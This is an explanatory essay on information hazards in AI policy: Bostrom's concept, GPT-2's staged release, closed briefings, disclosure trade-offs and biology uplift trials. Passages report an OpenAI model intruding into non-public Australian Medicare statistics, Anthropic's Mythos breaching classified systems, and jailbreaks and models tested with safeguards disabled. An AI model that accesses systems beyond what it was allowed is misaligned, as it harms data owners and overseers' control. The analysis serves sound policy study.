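# Information hazards in AI policy discussions, and why officials discuss sensitive matters in smaller groups

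## What an information hazard is, and what counts as a small setting

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Typical examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, which are dangerous if the wrong person reads them. Since 2019 AI companies and governments have applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, withholding some models and test results. Officials now hear about some of this material in meetings closed to the press and the public. The practice has critics as well as defenders, because it leaves out legislators, researchers and voters who have their own decisions to make about the technology.

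In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and may either do harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". He set false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. The harm must also result from someone learning something, so Bostrom does not count a dictator's order to invade, which causes harm as a command rather than as knowledge. The victim may be the person who learns the information, as in his example of a dying mother who hears that her son has been killed, or someone else, as when a would-be attacker learns it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has pointed out that some people use the term only for knowledge that hurts the knower, and so miss the cases most worth worrying about.

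Calling something an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should withhold it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", since information may do so much more good than harm that society still shares too little of it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. Sometimes the remedy is more information, because the danger comes from people knowing only part of the story. Convergence Analysis adds that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group prefers the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm. Without some such limit, the label would cover all of biology and would not help officials decide what to do.

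Misinformation is false or misleading, so a rumour that a safe medicine causes cancer falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, however many people it hurts. An information hazard can still lead to misinformation. For example, the code of a text generator is accurate technical information, but somebody can use it to mass-produce fake news.

A trade secret is information whose value to a firm depends on its competitors not having it. Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property as a type of information hazard because it harms the firm, but AI policy is mostly concerned with danger to the public, which a trade secret need not pose. Next year's price list, for example, is a trade secret that endangers nobody. Information can also be dangerous without being secret, as with the genome of the smallpox virus, which endangers a great many people and is in the public domain.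 A technique for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities may be both a trade secret and a hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such methods could be sensitive to share.

Classification is a legal status that a government gives information when it formally restricts access to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Some dangerous information, such as the published smallpox genome, is not classified. A classified file on a long-abandoned project may be harmless, but an unrepaired flaw in a military network is likely to be both classified and dangerous.

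The claim that a fact is hazardous deserves the most suspicion when the fact is embarrassing, because whoever holds it has a motive to call it a hazard. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that in June 2026 an AI model belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. News of the intrusion embarrassed OpenAI but did not help anyone repeat it. A step-by-step account of the route, published before the agency closed the gap, could have embarrassed the company and also helped others break in. Bostrom includes embarrassment among his types of hazard, but he also warns that policies of restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

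### How the idea reached AI policy

The question became practical for AI developers in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release a much smaller version but not the full model, its dataset or its training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and did not use Bostrom's term in the announcement. It admitted that it was unsure of the decision and that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

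OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages over nine months: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI monitored online forums, gave research partners access to the larger versions under negotiated agreements, and spoke about the model in venues including Congress (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). One partner, at Cornell University, surveyed people on how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported no strong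 evidence of actual misuse.

That last finding is hard to interpret because it fits equally well whether the delay gave others time to prepare or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated the model. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI did find people discussing misuse in public forums, and attributed this to the media attention that followed its own announcement. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

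Opinion at the time was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research is sustainable only if developers consider how people might misuse what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release, a side its author thought had not yet received much thoughtful input.

The borrowing from computer security soon drew criticism. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) agreed that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but argued that no one can assume the same of AI research. Which side benefits more depends on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.

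Withholding something also works only until it leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The preference for partial disclosure has nonetheless lasted, and it now extends beyond models to knowledge about risk. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely but giving detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies.

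### The officials, and why they depend on companies

Several kinds of officials take part in these discussions. Legislators write laws and hold inquiries, and regulators enforce rules on companies. Security agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, gather intelligence and protect government systems. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The British one, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are.

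The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It aimed to publish some of its results, while restricting proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. When an evaluation omits something, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the missing information is a trade secret, an information hazard or classified.

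All of these officials get many of their facts from AI companies. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at first exists only on its developer's computers, and the developer is usually the first to test it and see what goes wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that unless officials have some view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they know it exists.

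The Australian intrusion is a milder, real case that took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach without that email, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

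AI companies have promised, in loose terms, to tell governments more. In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, they agreed to "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) measures their conduct against that phrase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one company's pledge to inform governments because it relied on words such as "may" and "aim to".

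Officials do some testing of their own. By April 2026 the NSA was trying out Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios reported in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). But officials need access to test an unreleased model, and companies have a large say in who gets it. That same month, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, on its own cybersecurity model. Safety institutes in countries with no frontier developer have a less direct route to such information.

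### From the public hearing to the classified briefing

A setting counts as small if someone chooses who may listen, even if the group is large. For example, the first classified Senate briefing on AI, in July 2023, was for all 100 senators.

A public hearing is the most open arrangement. Witnesses answer legislators while the press and the public watch, and anyone may repeat what they hear and name the speaker. Kwon answered questions about Medicare at such a hearing in Sydney in October 2026, and newspapers could quote him at length.

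The host of an invited roundtable chooses the guests, typically officials, company staff and outside experts. The host also sets the terms for what guests may repeat, so an outsider can learn little from the word "roundtable" alone. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, has held private roundtables with technology and AI leaders, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). His committee has also held public hearings on the security risks of generative AI.

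Any group can adopt the Chatham House Rule for all or part of a meeting. The Rule is named after a London institute for international affairs, which adopted it in 1927, as Resources for the Future's *Chatham House Rule* explains. The host decides who attends. Under Chatham House's published wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. For example, an official could tell colleagues or a newspaper that a new model had found a serious flaw in banking software, but not which company's engineer had said so. The Rule protects speakers but does not stop a dangerous fact from spreading, so it is a weak safeguard against information hazards. Chatham House may hold an event off the record when the Rule is not strict enough.

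A closed session excludes the press and the public, whether or not its content is classified. Legislators, their staff and invited briefers attend, and what they may repeat depends on the legislative body's rules and any commitments they have made. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed Garbarino's committee in a closed session. An aide who attended told CyberScoop that it included a live demonstration of Mythos. Committee Democrats were also requesting a classified briefing from the company, so the closed session had evidently not covered everything they wanted to hear. After another briefing that spring, on models with their safeguards disabled, Representative August Pfluger said publicly that what he had seen was "very scary".

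A classified briefing is the most restricted of these settings. Only people the government permits to receive the information may attend, and they may share the classified content only with people who have a clearance and a need to know it. The 2023 Senate briefing took place in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a secure room at the Capitol, with the director of national intelligence and the deputy secretary of defense among the scheduled briefers, according to Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday*. Participants can still give a general impression afterwards. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told reporters that what he had learned was "eye-opening" (Fox News, 2023). Companies also give classified briefings, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did for Homeland Security Committee staff in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic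 meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

Information about a single test can surface in more than one setting. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a public hearing of the Senate banking committee that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The NSA declined to comment. Later that month, an unnamed US official confirmed that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Warner's remark alone did not let the public judge how serious those vulnerabilities were.

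## What kinds of information about AI are treated as hazardous

Information can be dangerous without being detailed. Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information is communicated, and five of these forms matter in AI policy: data, ideas, attention, templates and signals.

A data hazard comes from specific content, such as a blueprint. In AI, the clearest case is the file that holds a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone who copies the weights of a dangerous model has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. That idea alone may be enough for a well-prepared developer to work out the rest. In AI, if a company announces that a cheap form of training gave its model a striking new ability, a competent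 rival learns what to try and that it can work.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already available. An attacker has many methods to choose from and must find out which work best, so a list of the defenders' worst fears shortens the search. Suppose a safety institute ranked the published papers it thought most useful to a poisoner. The ranking would help a poisoner even though the papers were already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

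A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. Bostrom mentions bad role models and firms whose way of organising work a competitor could imitate. An AI company that labels every unfavourable test result "sensitive" without facing consequences shows other companies how to do the same.

A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person or group behind it. If a government laboratory stops publishing its results on a subject after always doing so, observers may guess that it has found something. In Bostrom's own example, serious scholars may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots to protect their reputations, leaving important research undone. A civil servant who brings up human extinction in a budget meeting on AI similarly risks their reputation.

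The form of the information determines which precautions can work. A company can restrict access to a file of model weights, but access controls do little to contain an idea that fits in one sentence.

### What policy groups keep back

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) divides hazardous technical information about AI into jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards, and "capability keys", which draw out unexpected abilities without much extra computing power. Officials and companies also restrict some information that fits neither category, such as test questions and intelligence assessments.

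Details that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon are the least controversial to restrict. They matter most to people who have the intent but lack the training, since a state weapons programme has its own experts. They also stay useful for a long time, because the biology of a virus and the chemistry of a poison change little or not at all. Details of cyberattacks help criminals as well as states, but often lose their value once someone repairs the software. In all these fields, a public report can say that a model gave testers substantial help, what sort of person would benefit and how the testers measured that help, while leaving out the questions and answers. This restraint is hard to maintain. Kembery points out that biologists may publish dangerous work even after their field became fairly alert to information hazards.

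Unrepaired weaknesses include flaws in ordinary software and jailbreaks for AI models, which anyone with an account may be able to use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix the problem for all users at once, but people who have downloaded a model can keep an unrepaired copy indefinitely. Slowing the spread of information about a weakness therefore helps most when a repair is on its way. Kembery compares a leak that each person passes to one other with a leak that each person passes to five. After five rounds, the slower leak has reached five more people and the faster one has reached 3,905. A delay of hours or days may be enough to distribute a repair. Until then, users can be told publicly that a repair is coming and what they should do.

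Test questions are sensitive because a developer could train a model to pass them, which is why the AI Safety Institute said it would keep its methods confidential. Questions about weapons are also dangerous because a good test of the difficult steps reveals what those steps are. A set of questions stops being useful when it leaks or when every new model can answer it. An institute can still publish the subjects it tests, its overall results and some retired questions, though a government may prefer to classify a whole benchmark, such as one that measures cyber ability.

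The case for hiding thresholds is weaker. A threshold is the test result at which a model counts as too dangerous to release. A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has released a model that crossed it.

Methods that raise a model's capability interest rival developers, foreign governments and, as costs fall, people with small budgets. Kembery's examples include datasets for further training, techniques for shrinking a model and ways of arranging prompts so that a model can carry out tasks on its own. These methods soon become outdated. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If the central rate held for five years, reaching a given level of ability would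 take about 140 times less computing power, with a range of about 25 to 2,600 times less across the interval. On those figures, withholding a method delays access to an ability but does not prevent it permanently.

A company can report what a model can do without explaining how the model gained that ability, although the report may still be an idea hazard. Kembery was also concerned about research that would help developers escape oversight. One example was DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind project on training models across scattered computers, which could weaken rules that rely on tracking large data centres. Kembery wanted someone to assess, before such research is published, how much it might help malicious people.

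Details of security at AI laboratories are useful to foreign intelligence services, thieves and dishonest employees. The layout of a network can be useful for longer than a stolen password, because it may stay the same for years. A public report can still show legislators how exposed the industry is without revealing any particular company's weaknesses. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues published a report for the research organisation RAND that set out about 38 ways of attacking a laboratory to steal its model weights. They concluded that no one could yet secure weights against the most capable states, as Kembery recounts.

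National capability assessments estimate what a country's own AI models and those of its rivals can do. A rival government that obtained one would learn how much the other side knew, and perhaps how it had found out. The estimate may be out of date within months, but an informant who contributed to it could remain useful, and in danger, for much longer. A public version can give the main conclusion, its date and how confident the analysts are. If officials withhold even that, legislators have to vote on budgets and export rules based on claims that outside experts cannot check.

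### A single flaw at five levels of detail

In an invented example, an AI model finds a serious flaw in a program that hospitals use to schedule operations. The model's developer could describe the discovery at any of five levels.

| Level | What the developer discloses | What an attacker gains before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI models can find serious flaws in widely used software | Almost nothing |
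| 2 | A model has found such a flaw in hospital scheduling software | A type of software to search |
| 3 | The name and version of the program | A single target |
| 4 | The part of the program affected and the kind of mistake | Most of the work of finding the flaw |
| 5 | Full, working instructions | The attack itself |

The serious hazard begins at level 3. Level 2 is only a mild attention hazard, unless so few companies make this software that an attacker could easily check every product. Level 1 is general knowledge, and legislators need it to understand why hospitals may want money for security.

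Capable models may have made level 3 more dangerous. An attacker who learns only the program's name must still find the flaw, which could take an expert a long time. But an attacker with a model as good as the developer's could use it on the program and perhaps reach level 5 without further help. The marginal uplift of a disclosure, meaning how much it adds to what a would-be attacker could already do or find, therefore depends on the tools its readers have.

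The right level also depends on when the information is shared and with whom. The program's maker needs level 5 immediately to reproduce and repair the flaw. Once a repair is available, hospitals need level 3 to know what to update, and level 4 helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Full instructions remain dangerous until every hospital has installed the repair.

### Could warning governments start a race?

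Some writers worry about the claim that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain lasting dominance over the others. The claim contains no technical detail, but officials who believe it have a reason to hurry, and rivals who see them hurrying have a reason to do the same. On this view, telling governments that AI will be decisive can be an attention hazard.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the story of an "AI arms race" rested on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warned that the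 mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an arms race. It described this as a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe.

A warning about AI can be hazardous partly because officials may remember only half of it. The idea that AI could be very powerful is easy to understand, but the reasons its developers might lose control of it are harder. An official who understands only that AI could be powerful may conclude that the safest course is to build it first.

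Events in Washington give this worry some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how several ideas spread among policymakers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. US policy then focused on slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips, although the first broad restrictions came a month before ChatGPT.

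This sequence does not prove that warnings caused the race. ChatGPT was a public demonstration of AI's abilities, and companies seeking military contracts had promoted the idea of a race for years. The Pentagon's request for AI funding had already begun to rise, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The article also draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it comes from critics of the race story.

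Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the story of a race for decisive advantage counts as one only if it is true. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of the country's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. If China is not racing towards AGI, the claim that it is racing is misinformation, and the remedy is to correct it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become true if enough people act on it. The separate forecast that AI will give someone a decisive advantage may still be right, but nobody can check it yet.

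Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that even if that forecast is right, it is a poor reason to race. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival about to lose the race would see a threat to its existence, which makes war more likely. Racing fast enough to win would also increase the risk that the winner loses control of its system.

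Bostrom makes a related argument about military research in general. A leading country may be unable to keep its secrets for more than about one generation of weapons. If it develops new generations faster, its lead may not grow, and both sides just reach more destructive weapons sooner. He also recalls that many scientists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but turned out to be unfounded.

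The argument against keeping quiet is that governments cannot regulate a risk they have not heard of. *The Closing Window* makes a version of this argument in calling for officials to have some view into AI development. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that existing laws would let a government take control of AGI as a security technology if it took AGI's potential seriously. Government control could keep dangerous systems from spreading widely, but it could also concentrate power and make the race more hostile, and the essay leaves open whether the result would be good. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* favours blunt warnings, and one of its model statements calls the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky". Officials are less likely to miss part of the message when a warning is this blunt.

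An official who hears about a risk will not necessarily act to reduce it. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Pete Hegseth said as US defence secretary that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth had evidently heard of the problem and still preferred speed.

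The case for silence has nevertheless weakened. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races already under way, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If he is right, advisers who say nothing cannot prevent a race from starting, and they leave officials to hear about AI mainly from people who want to win. A more useful precaution than silence is to explain the dangers of racing whenever one explains how powerful AI may become.

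### What does not count as a hazard

Some reasons people give for restricting information have little to do with public danger. Embarrassment, commercial loss, unsettled policy and alarm do not individually justify keeping the public uninformed about AI.

An agency that ignored a warning might say that publishing its correspondence would show attackers where its systems are weak. This could be partly true, because letters about a breach may contain technical details. One way to check is to remove those details and ask whether the agency still objects. If it does, it may be more worried about revealing who knew of the problem and when.

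Commercially valuable information is harder to separate from dangerous information because companies may keep both secret. Kembery observes that giving away a leading model's weights, design and training data would be close to "financial suicide" for the company that had paid for them. The company would keep them secret even if they were harmless, so outsiders cannot take the secrecy as evidence of danger.

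Companies can also profit from telling governments alarming things in private. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Because the claim was made in private, outside experts on China had no chance to dispute it.

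The same appeal to national security can be used to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use it strategically, and calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2024, for instance, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A company that did not want to publish its test results could similarly argue that they would help China. Results that included a method for drawing out a dangerous ability might help a rival, but just knowing that a model failed a test probably would not.

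People can also present unsettled policy as a hazard. Ministers who have not yet agreed on a rule may have good reasons to talk privately, but knowing about a proposed fine for late reporting would not help an attacker. Someone who wants to hide the disagreement can say that it would encourage adversaries, but should then have to explain what the adversaries would do. Sometimes there is a specific harm. For example, if companies learned of a planned ban on some kind of model, they might rush to release such models before it took effect. That reason for secrecy ends when the ban begins.

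Officials may also withhold information because they fear it will cause panic. Bostrom counts distress at bad news as a type of hazard, and a frightening report can do damage, for example if customers rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank after reading about a flaw in its software. But alarm at an accurate report may be justified, and may lead people to demand better protection. An official who predicts panic should be able to say what people would do and who would suffer. Secrecy may also fail to keep people calm. Ferguson notes that public unease about AI is growing in anticipation of harms, such as unemployment, that have not yet appeared and may never appear.

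People who make mistaken claims of hazard may sincerely believe them. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as dangerous. Written criteria would make such claims easier to check, but they have been rare. Kembery examined the information hazard policy that the AI company Conjecture published in 2022. The policy defined levels of secrecy but did not specify which technologies belonged at each level. It left that judgement largely to an appointed coordinator who would face no consequences for a mistake. As of mid-2024, Kembery knew of no other company that had released an explicit policy on information hazards. If more companies released one, outsiders could compare how strict the policies were and hold companies to account for leaks.

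## How a group judges whether disclosure does more harm than good

A group deciding whether to disclose something has to compare what defenders and the public would gain with the extra harm that attackers would do. In symbols, the net value of disclosure is

B − u × H

A group can compare the benefit of disclosure to defenders and public understanding with the extra harm it is expected to cause. To estimate that harm, the group multiplies the damage a successful attack would do by the marginal uplift, which is the amount by which disclosure raises the probability of that attack. The comparison favours disclosure if the benefit is larger. The extra harm counts only until attackers would have found the same information anyway, because secrecy protects nobody after that.

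Suppose the maker of the hospital scheduling software needs three months to repair the invented flaw, and attackers searching on their own find such flaws at a constant rate of 10% a month. The probability that they have not found this one after t months is e^(−0.1t), so the probability that they find it before the repair is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. Publishing full instructions would raise that to nearly 100%, so u is about 74 percentage points.

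Suppose that attackers who know of the flaw will use it, and that an attack would cost hospitals $10 million. Publication would add about $7.4 million to the expected harm. Even if an early warning would save hospitals $2 million by prompting some to disconnect the program, the developer should still wait for the repair. Once nearly every hospital has installed the repair, an attack might cost them only $500,000, and publication could be worthwhile if it helped other programmers avoid the same mistake.

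The result depends heavily on the rediscovery rate. If attackers with better AI tools found flaws at a rate of 50% a month, they would have a 78% chance of finding this one before the repair. Publication would then add only about $2.2 million to the expected harm, and the decision would be close. Secrecy also achieves less if the information might leak or the repair is slow. At the original rate of 10%, attackers would have a 70% chance of finding the flaw if the repair took a year.

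When harm builds up over time, as with the steady theft of patient records, the group should count the extra months of access that publication gives attackers. If the repair is three months away and attackers would otherwise find the flaw at a rate of 10% a month, the extra access averages (1 − e^(−0.3)) / 0.1, or about 2.6 months.

Nobody can look up the rediscovery rate of a flaw that only one company has found, but the group may not need an exact figure. In the hospital example, immediate publication is worthwhile only if attackers would find the flaw at a rate above about 54% a month. The group just has to decide whether the true rate is likely to be that high.

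The benefit to public understanding is harder to estimate, because nobody can say in advance how much good a better-informed vote on hospital security will do. A group that counts this benefit as zero because it can't measure it will withhold too much.

### When publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders

In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe set out what determines these quantities. They begin with whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They deliberately leave out the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group relied on it, all of them would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

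Shevlane and Dafoe would therefore count the 10% monthly rate if it comes from criminals finding the flaw themselves, but not if it comes from rival laboratories preparing their own papers. Their rule makes most sense where researchers can expect others to show similar restraint. If nobody else does, a laboratory that follows the rule may give up the benefits of publishing and delay attackers by only a few weeks.

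Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A paper may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and years of training. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Within this zone, a new scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

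How much disclosure helps defenders depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread. Software makers can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher in 2003 published a weakness in master-key systems for buildings, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Some knowledge does almost nothing for defenders. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear attack.

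Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Automatic detection could help, but it might require surveillance of calls, and attackers can use a detector to learn how to evade it. In tests of Grover, a model built to generate fake news, its detector had more difficulty with articles that had already passed through a detection filter.

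From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and defences against it, not economic growth, scientific progress or civilian control of research, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

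AI has changed some of these considerations since 2020. A chatbot that explains a difficult paper could enlarge the Goldilocks zone by helping people who could not have applied the paper alone. Attackers with capable models may also find software flaws sooner, leaving defenders less time to repair them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers an alternative to both full publication and silence by separating the evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. Navaie compares AI research to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects, but not the chemical process for making the drug.

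### Measuring marginal uplift

Even informed guesses about uplift can be badly wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

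The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. To succeed on the trial's main measure, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

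When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76) and 5.2% of the AI group (4 of 77) succeeded. An estimate of u based on the planning assumptions would have been 21.6 percentage points, but the measured difference was 1.4 points in favor of the internet group.

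This result does not rule out that the models helped. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, narrowly missing statistical significance (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The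 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate is also consistent with no benefit.

The trial has other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than in real work. They had four hours of training in using AI, and better prompting might have made the models more useful. Newer models might also do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured the effect of access to AI models, so it bears directly on whether to release a model but less on what an attacker would gain from one paper.

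On biology tasks done on a computer, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies of human uplift, including small ones that found no significant effect and a trial that reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

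These findings can all be true, because answering questions and handling living cells require different skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. A group judging a disclosure therefore needs to know which step is holding attackers back. The computer-based results are more relevant if attackers have the laboratory skills but lack a plan. If attackers cannot carry out the plan, much better written answers may add little to the danger.

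Hong and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish their own results. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board.

### When several people can each disclose

A board can settle whether to disclose information only if everyone who holds it accepts the board's decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

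The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each disclose alone, the one most optimistic about disclosure decides, so disclosure happens too often. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for the public, but each person's estimate of the value of disclosure contains a random error.

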